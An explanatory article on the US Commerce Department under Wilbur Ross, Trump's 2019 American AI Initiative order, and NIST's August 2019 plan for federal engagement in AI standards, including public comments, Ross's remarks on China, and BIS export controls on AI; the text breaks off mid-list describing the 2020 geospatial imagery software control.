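# The US Commerce Department under Wilbur Ross, the American AI Initiative and NIST's 2019 AI Standards Plan

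## What did the 2019 order on AI ask the Commerce Department to do?

Executive Order 13859 (the 2019 order) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to produce a plan for how the government would take part in developing technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump signed the order on 11 February 2019 to launch the American AI Initiative, his first administration's strategy for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The order also instructed federal agencies on research, data, training and the protection of American technology. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department, wrote the standards plan and submitted it that August.

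Wilbur Ross was Secretary of Commerce from 28 February 2017 to 20 January 2021. The U.S. Department of Commerce described him on its biographical page, *Wilbur Ross*, as the administration's principal voice of business.

Ross's department had very mixed duties. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Bureaus and offices* lists the Census Bureau and the oceans and weather agency as well as the three offices that matter most for AI. NIST, founded in 1901, is the national measurement institute. It does not regulate anyone, and according to StandardsPortal, a reference site on standards, it guides other agencies' standards work but does not control it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* gives semiconductors as an example. The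 Patent and Trademark Office grants patents, including patents on AI inventions.

### How the United States makes technical standards

A technical standard is a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common use. It can define a term or specify the steps of a test, the format in which two computers exchange data, or the strength of a part. For AI, a standard might define "accuracy" for a face-recognition system and specify the test that measures it.

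The official American definition of a standard is in Circular A-119, a standing instruction to agencies from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The current revision (OMB 2016) excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published list of AI principles is not a standard by this definition.

The United States leaves most standards-writing to private organisations, such as engineering societies and trade associations, and to international bodies in which private experts do much of the work. Committees of company representatives, academics and officials debate a draft until they broadly agree. The result is a voluntary consensus standard, which nobody must follow unless a law or contract makes it binding. To qualify under the circular, a body must admit interested parties, prevent any single interest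 from dominating, deal fairly with objections and hear appeals. It must also reach consensus, which OMB defined as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. If a standard depends on patented technology, the body's rules must make that technology available on non-discriminatory terms, either free or for a reasonable royalty.

OMB's reasons for this arrangement are mostly practical. The government saves the cost of writing its own standards and can buy goods more cheaply, companies have an incentive to write standards that serve national needs, and officials can draw on expertise that is largely in industry. Trade law also supports the arrangement, because it bars federal agencies from using standards to create unnecessary obstacles to foreign commerce.

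In the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, the U.S. Congress required federal agencies to use consensus standards unless doing so would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that relies on this exception must send OMB an explanation through NIST. The system is still in use, and NIST compiled reports from 23 agencies for the 2024 fiscal year.

Congress also told agencies to help write standards when that serves the public interest and fits their missions and budgets. Under OMB's rules, agency staff may debate, vote and chair committees on an equal footing with the other members. Staff should avoid even the appearance of undue influence, and their participation does not commit the government to the outcome. If a private body is likely to publish a usable standard in time, the agency should take part in that work, or at least monitor it, rather than write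 its own.

When Trump's 2019 order asked the Commerce Department for a plan for AI standards, the Secretary of Commerce already had a long-standing role in federal standards policy. The Secretary coordinates how the executive branch carries out the circular, supports an interagency committee on standards policy that NIST chairs, and reports to OMB. The U.S. Code (2021) also lists coordinating government standards work with that of the private sector among NIST's functions.

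### The text of the order

The full text takes up six pages of the Federal Register's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It begins with the claim that the United States leads the world in AI research and deployment, and with a policy of keeping that lead. Five principles follow:

- The country must drive technological breakthroughs in AI across government, industry and universities.
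- It must drive the development of "appropriate technical standards" and lower the barriers to testing and deploying AI safely.
- It must train workers to develop and use AI.
- It must foster public trust in AI and protect civil liberties, privacy and "American values".
- It must promote an international environment that opens markets to American AI companies, while protecting critical technology from acquisition by rivals.

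Trump then directed the agencies carrying out the initiative to pursue six objectives. They were to sustain investment in AI research, widen access to federal data and computing, reduce barriers to the use of AI, shape technical standards, train researchers and users, and carry out an action plan to protect the American advantage. Most of these objectives restate the order's principles as tasks, but the one on standards goes further than the matching principle. It told agencies to ensure that standards minimise vulnerability to malicious attack and "reflect Federal priorities for innovation, public trust, and public confidence", and to develop international standards that promote those priorities.

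That wording does not fit well with Circular A-119, because an official who is one of many members on a committee can argue for federal priorities but cannot ensure that the committee adopts them.

Throughout the order, the United States was to encourage AI research and open foreign markets while guarding its technology against "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Trump issued a separate national security memorandum on protecting the technology the same day, and the action plan was part of that memorandum.

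The order never names China, but observers immediately connected it to China. In *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding*, an analysis for Bloomberg Government, Cornillie read the order as a clear response to Beijing, which had pledged to lead the world in AI by 2030. The trade publication CIO Dive (2019) linked the order's language about acquisition by competitors to the accusations of intellectual property theft in the tariff dispute with China.

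Section 9 of the order defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research, prototypes, data sets and standards. That describes a budget category, so it doesn't help anyone decide which software counts as AI.

### Commerce's two assignments

The main assignment is in section 6(d). Within 180 days, which meant by 10 August 2019, the Secretary of Commerce had to issue a plan, through the director of NIST, for federal engagement in developing standards and related tools for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. NIST was to lead the work, with whichever other agencies Ross chose to involve, and to consult companies, universities and non-governmental groups. The plan had to cover:

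- the federal government's priority needs for standards in the development and deployment of AI;
- the standards bodies that agencies should seek to join, with the goal of establishing or supporting American technical leadership there;
- the opportunities for American leadership in AI standardisation, and the challenges to it.

All of this had to be consistent with Circular A-119, which narrowed the task considerably. Ross had to give the White House a plan for taking part in a standards process run by private bodies. Section 6(d) did not require NIST to write an AI standard or make anyone follow one.

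The order asked for a plan, but the administration's publicity blurred this. The White House's *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described NIST as leading the development of the standards themselves. The U.S. Department of Energy's copy of the fact sheet, *White House Fact Sheet* (2019), widened this to "technical and safety standards". NIST (2019) was more careful in its statement three days after the signing. It quoted the order's request, and its director, Walter Copan, spoke of efforts to "support the development of standards". He also called people's trust in AI a key to its adoption.

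Commerce's other assignment, in section 5(b), was to give AI priority when allocating high-performance computers. The order gave the same assignment to Defense, Health and Human Services, Energy, NASA and the National Science Foundation. The agencies could carry it out by giving AI projects more of their discretionary machine time. The order required this only "to the extent appropriate" and set no target or deadline. Much of the work probably fell to agencies other than Commerce. Energy Secretary Rick Perry said in the fact sheet that his department had five of the world's ten fastest supercomputers.

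The order also gave Commerce some general duties. Every agency had to review its data and models for material that outside AI researchers could use, a significant task for Commerce because it includes the Census Bureau. Agencies that performed or funded research, and that the initiative's coordinators designated, had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets.

The broader powers went to the White House and to committees around it, as a list of the main assignments makes plain.

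| Who | Assignment | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Director of OMB (budget office) | Ask the public which federal data and models AI researchers need | 90 days |
| Director of OMB | Update guidance on inventories of federal data and source code | 120 days |
| Director of OMB | Write a memorandum to all agencies on how to approach AI regulation | 180 days |
| Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (science office) | Help with the regulation memorandum and the protective action plan; receive agencies' AI spending plans | Spending plans every year |
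| Select Committee on AI (interagency) | Coordinate the initiative; advise on AI education; report on cloud computing for research | 90 days for education, 180 for cloud computing |
| National Security Adviser | Organise an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI | 120 days |
| Secretary of Commerce | Issue the standards plan, through NIST | 180 days |
| Secretary of Commerce and five other agency heads | Give AI priority in high-performance computing | None |

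The science office mattered more than its line in the table suggests, since Cornillie reported that it had drafted much of the strategy.

The order called for OMB's regulation memorandum and NIST's standards plan in the same section and with the same deadline, but it gave the memorandum much more force. Agencies with regulatory powers had to submit plans for complying with the memorandum within 180 days of its release, while nobody had to send Ross a response to the standards plan.

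The order gave Commerce no named role in protecting American AI. The National Security Adviser was to organise the action plan for this with the science office and the recipients of the security memorandum, whom the order does not list, and the plan could be classified in whole or in part. The order does not mention BIS, export controls or the patent office. Commerce could still act under its existing powers. CIO Dive recalled that the department had alarmed Silicon Valley the year before by listing AI among the technologies whose export it might restrict.

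### First reactions

Business groups were pleased with the initiative. Joshua Bolten, who headed the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, said in its *Business Leaders Applaud Administration's AI Initiative* (2019) that investment now would be the key to American leadership later. Christian Troncoso of the software trade group BSA told CIO Dive that he welcomed a strategy that took federal research and access to government data seriously.

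Members of both parties in Congress praised the order. Roger Wicker, the Republican whose committee oversees NIST, predicted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Statement on President Trump's Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* that it would keep the country a leader in emerging technology. The *Heinrich Statement On The American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2019), from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, welcomed an announcement "to invest more" in AI. Heinrich used the occasion to launch a Senate AI Caucus with the Republican Rob Portman. Wicker's office also spoke of "boosting investment," but the order could only encourage the investment that both senators credited it with.

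Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was less enthusiastic. In *Sen. Warner on Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2019), published by his office, he applauded the opening of federal data sets but objected to a "laissez-faire approach" that gave too little thought to misuse. He also complained that the order treated workers almost as an afterthought and, despite its references to adversaries, offered little concrete guidance on hostile uses of AI.

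The most common complaint was that the order contained no new funding. Its closing provisions made everything "subject to the availability of appropriations". O'Brien (2019) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump calls for investment in artificial intelligence*, that the administration regarded funding as a matter for Congress. Erik Brynjolfsson, a management professor at MIT, told him that other countries, especially China, were investing much more aggressively and closing the gap. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Cornillie that without additional funding the initiative "likely will fall flat".

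For comparison, Vanian (2019), in *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money*, cited nearly $1.85 billion from France by 2022, $1.3 billion from the United Kingdom, and China's aim of a $150 billion AI industry by 2030. The Chinese figure is a target for the size of an industry, so it is not comparable with the other two, which are public spending. The US government was also spending money on AI. According to Cornillie, the Pentagon had requested about $1.9 billion for AI-related programmes in fiscal 2019 alone. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, made a narrower and fairer complaint. His technology policy group otherwise welcomed the order, but he wanted the administration to ask Congress for significant funding increases and not merely "reprogram existing funds". He also warned it against restricting AI exports.

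A president cannot appropriate money by executive order, and Muro, another Brookings scholar, told Education Week (2019) that this one would work mainly as a "signaling mechanism to Congress". The lack of new money affected standards work because the 1995 law ties agencies' participation in standards bodies to their budgets, and OMB's circular lists memberships, travel and staff among the things an agency may have to pay for. Ross had to plan for American leadership in these bodies without new money to send people to them.

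## What does the August 2019 standards plan say?

NIST submitted the standards plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), on 9 August 2019, one day before the deadline. The plan advises federal agencies on how to take part in writing AI standards. Its main recommendation is that the government should commit to "deeper, consistent, long-term engagement" in this work. The plan contains no AI standard, and its recommendations come with no budget or deadlines.

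NIST also gave a usable definition of AI, which the 2019 order lacked. The definition covers software or hardware that can learn to solve complex problems, make predictions, or perform tasks that require human-like abilities such as vision, planning and communication.

### How NIST wrote it

On 1 May 2019 NIST published a request for information in the Federal Register. It asked 18 questions, including where the United States was lagging in AI standards and whether the government's usual reliance on private leadership was adequate. Several organisations said they could not answer by the end of May, so NIST gave them until 10 June. It received 97 comments. More than 400 people joined a workshop on 30 May, about half of them online, with speakers from Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the White House science office.

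NIST released a draft on 2 July and took comments until 19 July. Its director, Walter Copan, said at the time that the government should work with industry and academia to make the most of AI "while ensuring safety, privacy and security". NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 submissions on the draft, mostly from companies, trade associations and federal agencies. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *NIST draft plan for AI standards development*, urged readers worried about AI safety to submit comments. Its author expected officials to respond as they usually do to serious concerns, by saying that the matter was important and that they would look into it.

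NIST then had three weeks to revise the text. It announced the result on 12 August in *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*, where Copan said the plan would help the government support standards that are "flexible and inclusive". Michael Kratsios, the government's chief technology officer, went much further, saying that federal guidance on standards would ensure that AI benefits the American people, which is more than advice on committee work can do. Ross does not appear in either announcement.

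### What changed after the draft

The final text of *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) keeps the four recommendations from NIST's draft but changes many details, and some of the new wording came straight from comments on the draft. Day (2019), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for global cooperation on a consistent set of "rules of the road" and for a distinction between technical and non-technical standards. Both passages appear almost word for word in the final text. Microsoft (2019) wanted specialists in law and ethics, not engineers, to handle legal and ethical questions, and NIST added this too.

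The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), three groups that study risks from AI and other technologies, jointly proposed ten changes. NIST adopted two of them word for word. One was a statement that standards should help AI systems function in a "robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles". The other added security to the list of things test methods should check.

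Other changes made the government's role more modest. In the draft, agencies were to "lead" in benchmarking and in open-source and other unconventional projects. Microsoft objected that industry should lead most open-source work, and in the final plan agencies "spur" the benchmarks and "advance" the projects. NIST also cut the phrase "regardless of resources" from its call for standards bodies to admit everyone who wants to take part. That phrase was a significant promise because participants in standards work often pay for their own membership and travel.

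NIST also changed the list of qualities that make AI trustworthy, removing privacy and adding objectivity and accountability. The safety groups had asked for accountability and fairness, but the final list does not include fairness. The final plan names the Department of Commerce as the lead agency for tasks where the draft suggested NIST, with a note that NIST leads the department's work.

### The nine areas for standards

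NIST sorted AI standards into nine areas and recorded whether any approved standards existed in each. It also judged which areas were ready for more standards work and which first needed research.

| Area | Approved standards available in 2019? | NIST's view of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and terminology | Yes | Ready |
| Data and knowledge | Yes | Ready (data) |
| Human interaction | Yes | Ready |
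| Metrics | Yes | Ready |
| Networking | Yes | Ready |
| Performance testing and reporting | Yes | Ready |
| Safety | Yes | Needs research |
| Risk management | Yes | Needs research |
| Trustworthiness | No, only in development | Some aspects need research |

The yeses in the table overstate how many AI standards existed, because NIST counted standards that committees had written for other technologies. Its example for risk management is a standard on information security, and its example for networking is a guide to wireless communication in vehicles. An agency could use both with an AI system, but neither would help it find out whether the system's decisions are sound. Trustworthiness, which covers accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security, was the only area where NIST found no applicable standards from other technologies.

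A second, shorter table covers non-technical standards that might inform policy. Governance and privacy had some available. Societal and ethical considerations had none.

### Tools, and the example of text retrieval

A standard for accuracy is of little use without a way to measure accuracy, so NIST also asked for supporting tools: shared data sets, metrics, test methods, benchmarks, testbeds, documented examples of use, methods for representing knowledge, and ways to audit a system's output.

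The plan's main example is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST started in 1992 to compare search systems. Participants test their systems on the same carefully built collections, so differences in scores reflect the systems and not the data. TREC helped establish measures such as precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the system retrieves. If a collection holds 100 relevant documents and a system returns 50 documents, 40 of them relevant, the system's precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. A developer who reported only the precision would hide the fact that the system missed 60 relevant documents.

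More than 250 groups have taken part in TREC, and NIST cites research crediting its data with reviving the field of information retrieval. Participation is voluntary, which makes TREC a good model for an agency with no regulatory powers. But search is unusually easy to test, because people can judge whether a document answers a query. NIST acknowledged that each of its existing programmes served a single domain and that AI needed tests across many more.

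### How agencies should choose their committees

NIST gave agencies five tests for deciding which standards efforts are worth their time. The tests of consensus, balance and openness largely restate Circular A-119, though NIST added that AI committees need ethicists, economists and lawyers. The standards should also be useful worldwide without becoming trade barriers or locking in particular products. Finally, the work should be "multi-path", meaning that agencies should consider industry consortia and open-source projects alongside traditional standards bodies.

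Once an agency has chosen an effort, it can engage at one of four levels:

- **Monitoring:** staff follow the committee's work.
- **Participation:** staff comment on drafts and contribute material, perhaps as observers.
- **Influencing:** staff build relationships with the main participants, offer expertise and argue for the agency's needs in formal and informal discussions.
- **Leading:** staff convene the group, edit the standard, represent the group to other bodies, or sit on a standards body's board.

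NIST did not explain how to decide which level of engagement suits which case. The draft's heading for this passage was "Prioritizing Levels of U.S. Government Engagement". The final version drops "Prioritizing", which makes the heading more accurate.

### The four recommendations

| Recommendation | Main actions | Suggested leads |
|---|---|---|
| Improve knowledge and coordination | Appoint a Standards Coordinator | An interagency subcommittee on AI |
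| | Reinforce existing federal policies on standards and data | OMB |
| | Train staff and give them a career path in standards | Commerce, Office of Personnel Management |
| Research trustworthiness | Do the research on which standards depend | Commerce, National Science Foundation, other research funders |
| | Develop metrics and test data | Commerce, research funders |
| | Study how to manage risk | Research funders |
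| Expand public-private partnerships | Join more standards work, especially early on | None |
| | Encourage benchmarks for trustworthiness | Commerce |
| | Study how ethics bears on standards | National Science Foundation, Commerce |
| Engage internationally | Champion American priorities | None |
| | Exchange information with like-minded countries; track foreign strategies | Commerce, State, Justice |

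The two actions closest to the purpose of the 2019 order, joining more standards work and promoting American priorities abroad, have no lead agency. According to a footnote, every agency with an interest in AI should consider what it could contribute, which makes it hard to hold any one agency responsible.

The Information Technology Industry Council's *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019) asked for a coordination board with members from every relevant agency, a stronger arrangement than the single coordinator NIST kept. The trade association wanted a board partly because agencies often lack the money to attend meetings and could share the work.

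The plan's four recommendations are advice about what the government "should" do, although a later NIST summary page, *Plan for Federal AI Standards Engagement*, says the government "will" carry them out.

### An illustration: buying an image-recognition system

NIST set out five practical steps for agencies. Suppose a federal highways agency wants to buy software that finds cracks in photographs of bridges.

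1. **Identify the use.** The agency decides that the software will sort photographs so that engineers can inspect the worst bridges first. A missed crack is therefore much more serious than a false alarm.
2. **Learn the rules.** Staff read Circular A-119 and find that they should use a voluntary consensus standard where a suitable one exists.
3. **Look for standards and gaps.** They find standards for data formats and established measures of how well software locates an object in an image. They find no agreed test of how reliably it spots cracks in rain or poor light.
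4. **Use what exists.** The agency writes the suitable standards into its contract.
5. **Help to fill the gap.** It looks for other agencies that inspect dams or runways and decides how deeply to engage. It might begin by monitoring the international committee that was drafting a report on the robustness of neural networks, the kind of software that most image recognition uses. Later it could train an engineer to take part and contribute its own photographs for testing.

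The steps are sensible, but the agency needs its software long before the committee finishes. Microsoft raised this problem in its comments, saying that buyers in a young market cannot insist on standards that nobody has written yet. The agency would have to devise its own test for bad weather and decide how many missed cracks it could accept.

### Which standards bodies should agencies join?

Trump's order required the plan to identify the standards bodies that agencies should seek to join. NIST wrote that the plan "intentionally does not single out" any of them for priority, because federal policy lets each agency decide where to participate based on its own needs and because new standards projects keep appearing in a field as fast-moving as AI.

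Some evidence supports the second reason. IEEE (2019), the engineering society, told NIST on 19 July that it had approved seven more relevant projects since its 28 May submission, so a fixed list would have been out of date before NIST finished the plan.

Even so, neither reason justifies leaving the question unanswered. A recommendation from NIST would not have taken the decision away from the agencies, and NIST could have updated its list every year. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2019), a research centre at Georgetown University, had suggested in its comments that if NIST did not want to name priority bodies, it could set out a timetable or a process for selecting them, but NIST did neither. The draft does not contain the sentence declining to single out a body, so NIST added it after receiving these comments.

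An appendix to the plan lists bodies that were working on AI. The most important are IEEE and SC 42, a joint committee set up in 2017 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The list shows only where work was under way. The safety groups had asked NIST to match each of its areas to the bodies and standards that covered it. This would have given agencies a guide, but NIST did not do it.

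The order had also asked for the government's priority needs. The plan's nine areas cover nearly everything, so they do little to set priorities, although the plan usefully separates areas that were ready from those that needed research. NIST met the order's request only in part on these two points.

### When to write a standard

NIST argued that standards can come too early or too late. A committee that writes a standard before researchers understand the technology may lock in a poor method and discourage better ones. If it waits too long, companies will already have built their systems around something else, and the dominant firms will have little reason to change.

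This is compatible with the advice to join standards work early, because a committee settles its scope and leadership at the start. An agency can benefit from attending the first meetings even if the standard should not be published for years.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the form of a standard could reduce the danger of setting it too soon. A performance-based standard for the bridge software would state what share of cracks it must find, while a prescriptive one might require a certain type of neural network. The performance-based standard could still apply after a change in technology that made the prescriptive one useless. NIST also preferred performance-based standards, but did not connect them to its argument about timing.

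They are only a partial answer because, as Microsoft pointed out, the right metrics and thresholds change when a field moves quickly, so a standard can preserve an outdated measure as easily as an outdated method. NIST's remedy was to revise standards regularly, which is reasonable but adds work for agencies that were already short of people to send.

### Caution on ethics

NIST reported broad agreement that AI standards must take ethics into account, but thought it unclear how to do this, or whether there was yet enough scientific basis for doing so. It found some consensus that attention to ethics should depend on the risk to people, that standards governing personal information should cover privacy, and that systems should be safe throughout their life cycle.

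The safety groups objected to the first point because it could imply that low-risk systems need no ethical scrutiny. SIIA (2019), a software trade association, supported the point. NIST kept the principle and specified that risk includes the type, likelihood and consequences of harm as well as its degree. This is an improvement, but someone still has to judge the risk before deciding how much ethical attention a system deserves, and that judgement is partly ethical.

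The groups also wanted NIST to acknowledge in this passage that work on ethical standards was already under way. IEEE had been developing a series on subjects such as transparency and algorithmic bias since 2016. NIST listed the series in an appendix but did not revise its doubts about whether the scientific basis for such standards exists. Developing standards is one way to find out whether it does, although unfinished projects do not prove it.

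They objected most sharply to a sentence that let the owners of AI systems decide which risks to accept. They noted that the makers of self-driving cars do not make such decisions in isolation, and that the risks fall on other people too. They asked NIST to delete the sentence. NIST kept the sentence but added users alongside owners and required both to act "within existing regulations and policies". Pedestrians are neither owners nor users, so the revised sentence protects them only as far as existing rules do.

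### Foreign governments and national advantage

NIST wrote that some governments manage standards centrally and use them to support domestic industry, "sometimes at the expense of a competitive, open marketplace". It asked for special attention to this practice so that it would not impede American interests. NIST did not name China in this passage or in its recommendations. Chinese companies appear only in an appendix on software tools, which includes benchmarks from Alibaba and Baidu and mentions Huawei among the supporters of a format for exchanging AI models. Reporters did name China, and *The US government wants to set standards in AI* (Smolaks, 2019) presented the plan as part of a race against it.

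The Information Technology Industry Council disliked the idea of such a race. It argued that nobody should treat standardisation as "a venue for achieving national advantage", and that leadership means building consensus and producing good standards that people adopt, regardless of how many committee posts a country holds. NIST shared the preference for open, industry-led work. *NIST's Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement* (Pozza and Ruff, 2019), a newsletter article from the law firm Wiley, called industry engagement a centrepiece of the plan. But NIST still told agencies to champion American priorities, and it described leadership largely as holding posts. Its method differed from that of the governments it criticised, because American officials would have to persuade a committee of private experts.

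### Would the market produce safety standards?

The most serious criticism was about work that private companies would not do. In *Standards for AI Governance*, published that April by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cihon (2019) argued that international standards could build trust between states and between competing AI laboratories, and keep attention on safety. But Cihon thought market forces were too weak to spread standards for fundamental research, which is far from producing anything to sell.

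In June the same three safety groups (2019), with Cihon as one of their contacts, argued to NIST that companies adopt standards because customers, insurers or regulators reward them for it. They said these rewards are strongest for products already on the market, so demand from companies understates the need for standards on safety research. In July the Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave the example of MLPerf, an early industry benchmark that measured training performance and did little to address safety or security.

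NIST responded with its second recommendation, on research into trustworthiness. This addresses part of the problem, because researchers must invent a safety test before anyone can standardise it, but it does not give companies a reason to use the test. The safety groups and the Georgetown centre proposed a national AI testbed at NIST, where researchers could share government data and other resources. NIST endorsed testbeds in general but did not propose a national one.

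The safety groups wanted NIST to announce that standards would become requirements in future federal contracts, which could have given companies the missing incentive to help write good ones. The Information Technology Industry Council warned that contracts tied to a single standard could raise costs and shut out better products. NIST leaned toward the industry's position and advised agencies to be flexible. It could have satisfied both sides by announcing future safety requirements without committing agencies to any one standard.

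Cihon and NIST also had different goals for international work. Cihon's *AI & Global Governance* (2019), published six days after the draft, described standards as a first step towards guardrails on the competition over AI. NIST's fourth recommendation aimed to serve American economic and national security needs, and it proposed working with "like-minded" countries. Cooperation with friendly countries is easier to arrange, but it does less to build trust between rivals.

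## How did Ross and his department speak and act on AI and China?

Ross often spoke about China as a technological rival but rarely mentioned AI. His department acted on AI mainly through export controls, which limit what American companies may sell or disclose to foreigners. In one case these controls worked against the standards plan, because the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei took part in many of the international committees where NIST wanted the United States to do more.

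### Ross on China and technology

Ross worried about Chinese technology from early in his term. He told reporters in May 2017 that the American semiconductor industry was still dominant but that China's planned investment in its own chipmakers threatened it, according to the Taipei Times (2017). He was considering a national security review of semiconductors under a 1962 trade law he was already using to investigate steel and aluminium.

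In spring 2018 Ross spoke at the annual conference of BIS, his department's export control bureau. The theme that year was emerging technologies. In *Prepared Remarks for Secretary Wilbur Ross*, he named the response to "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan for the rapid development of advanced industries, as a major focus. He wanted tighter export controls, but not so tight that they harmed American innovation. He also said the case of ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken American export rules, showed that China still depended on American technology in a number of areas.

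He described the rivalry most fully that November, in a speech to the Council on Competitiveness, whose members come from business, universities and labour. Ross (2018), in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross*, joked that someone could take the 1985 report that led to the council's founding, white out the date and type in 2018. He said the challenge was at least as big as before, but now came from China instead of Japan. He accused China of forcing companies to hand over technology, stealing secrets through computer networks, infiltrating American companies and universities, and using state venture capital to overpay for access to breakthroughs.

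Ross wanted to respond by getting more commercial use out of the $150 billion that the government spent on research each year, rather than by copying Chinese planning. He said the American government could not "simply dictate industrial policy". He admitted that doing so might in some ways make it easier to compete with China, but thought it contrary to a free-market economy.

This is close to the thinking behind the American standards system. But Ross was willing to intervene in particular industries. In *Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*, given at the BIS conference in July 2019, he credited tariffs with raising the share of steelmaking capacity in use from 74% in 2017 to almost 82%.

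His main subject that day was keeping American technology away from the Chinese military. He said the department was updating its export controls because of China's "civil-military fusion" strategy, which uses civilian technology to modernise the armed forces. He told companies that it was wrong to trade sensitive source code for access to a foreign market, "however lucrative that market might be". He reported that since the start of 2017 BIS had added 182 companies to its Entity List, 49 of them Chinese. Sending American goods or technology to the foreign organisations on this list requires a licence.

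Ross used stronger language later in 2019, in a speech to a public-private partnership for the security of Americans abroad. In *Keynote Remarks by Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*, he said he was "genuinely frightened" by what his department had learned from investigating Huawei and ZTE. He said a spy no longer had to be a man in a trench coat and could now be an almost invisible spot on a chip or code buried in a phone's software.

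### Ross on AI itself

Ross did not mention AI in the prepared text of any of these four speeches, even when his department was working on it. He spoke to the Council on Competitiveness days after BIS had listed AI among the technologies it might control, and he gave the July 2019 speech while NIST was taking comments on its draft AI standards plan.

Ross's only known statement in office directly about AI dates from October 2020, when the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published *Public Views on Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property Policy*. In the press release, Ross noted that Trump had launched the American AI Initiative and said that as AI advanced, the United States would "not cede leadership in global innovation". He had used the same phrase in June in *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies to More Fully Engage*, a US Department of Commerce release about Huawei.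 The sentence that follows it there, about "harnessing American ingenuity", is nearly identical to one in the October release. The October statement was therefore mostly stock text about technology with a reference to AI added.

The patent office's report dealt more with AI than Ross's statement did. It covered about 200 comments from companies, law firms, academics, foreign patent offices and others. Most commenters thought American law was well equipped for the issues AI raised, though many urged the office to follow developments closely.

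The Commerce Department had a position on AI before Trump's 2019 order, but Ross left it to other officials to explain in public. David Redl, who ran the department's telecommunications and information agency, gave a speech on AI in Brussels four months before the order. Redl (2018), in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Redl at Forum Europe*, said that NIST considered AI a strategic priority and could provide tools to measure AI systems. He thought that without such tools, worries about performance and trustworthiness might stifle innovation. He also described American participation in a group drafting AI principles at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

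Ross had a small part in the administration's work on AI and jobs. In March 2019, he and Ivanka Trump, an adviser to the president, launched a board to advise on education and training for American workers. The White House listed the board on its AI pages.

No statement by Ross on AI safety turns up in his speeches, his department's releases or his later interviews. In *'Risks and Returns'*, a review of Ross's 2024 memoir of the same name, Scutts described mentioning AI to Ross in conversation. Ross replied that the principles of his Wall Street career still applied, and advised people to find a niche and keep marketing themselves.

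Since leaving office, Ross has discussed AI chips as a matter of trade and security. When Forbes (2025) asked him in April 2025 about new restrictions on the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits, he talked about tariffs and bargaining. *‘Rare earths are a very useful weapon for China’* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he was more direct that October, warning that China could well interpret an embargo on advanced AI chips as an act of war and might blockade Taiwan, which makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

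By December 2026 Ross was warning against the opposite mistake, loosening the limits on chip exports to China, which he thought would have severe consequences (Bennett, 2026, *US could face ‘severe’ consequences in China’s ‘relentless’ push for chip dominance*). The two warnings are compatible if Ross favours strict limits that stop short of an embargo, which would also fit his 2018 call for a balance.

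### From eleven branches of AI to one kind of software

In August 2018 Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act, which authorised the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Congress did not define emerging technologies, so the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had to work out what they were. It began that November by asking the public in *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which listed 14 categories under consideration.

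AI was one of the categories, and BIS divided it into 11 branches that covered nearly all of the field. They included neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, game playing, deepfakes, AI cloud services, AI chips and expert systems, an old type of program that can help people make decisions.

BIS used the notice to collect comments before proposing rules, and the notice itself did not restrict anything. BIS said it did not seek to extend its authority to fundamental research. The law required officials to consider how far foreign countries had developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. These tests make it hard to justify controls on AI methods that researchers worldwide already use.

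Companies made much the same point in their comments to BIS. *Defining “Emerging Technologies”*, by Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson, reviewed the comments when BIS had published more than 230 of them. Amazon argued that AI was "not emerging", because it was already everywhere after decades of development. Facebook described AI research as inherently international. Google feared losing talented staff, so it asked for an exemption for disclosures to foreigners inside the United States, which the rules treat as exports. Microsoft proposed restricting particular uses and users instead of the technology itself. Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, and his colleagues expected BIS to propose a rule around the end of summer 2019.

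The first control clearly aimed at AI came in January 2020, and it was far narrower than the list of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) applies to software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI often used on images, to analyse pictures of the earth's surface. The software needs an export licence only if it does all of the following:

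1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out examples of an object, such as a vehicle.
2. It adjusts these examples to reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network to detect the object from the examples.
4. It uses the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns.

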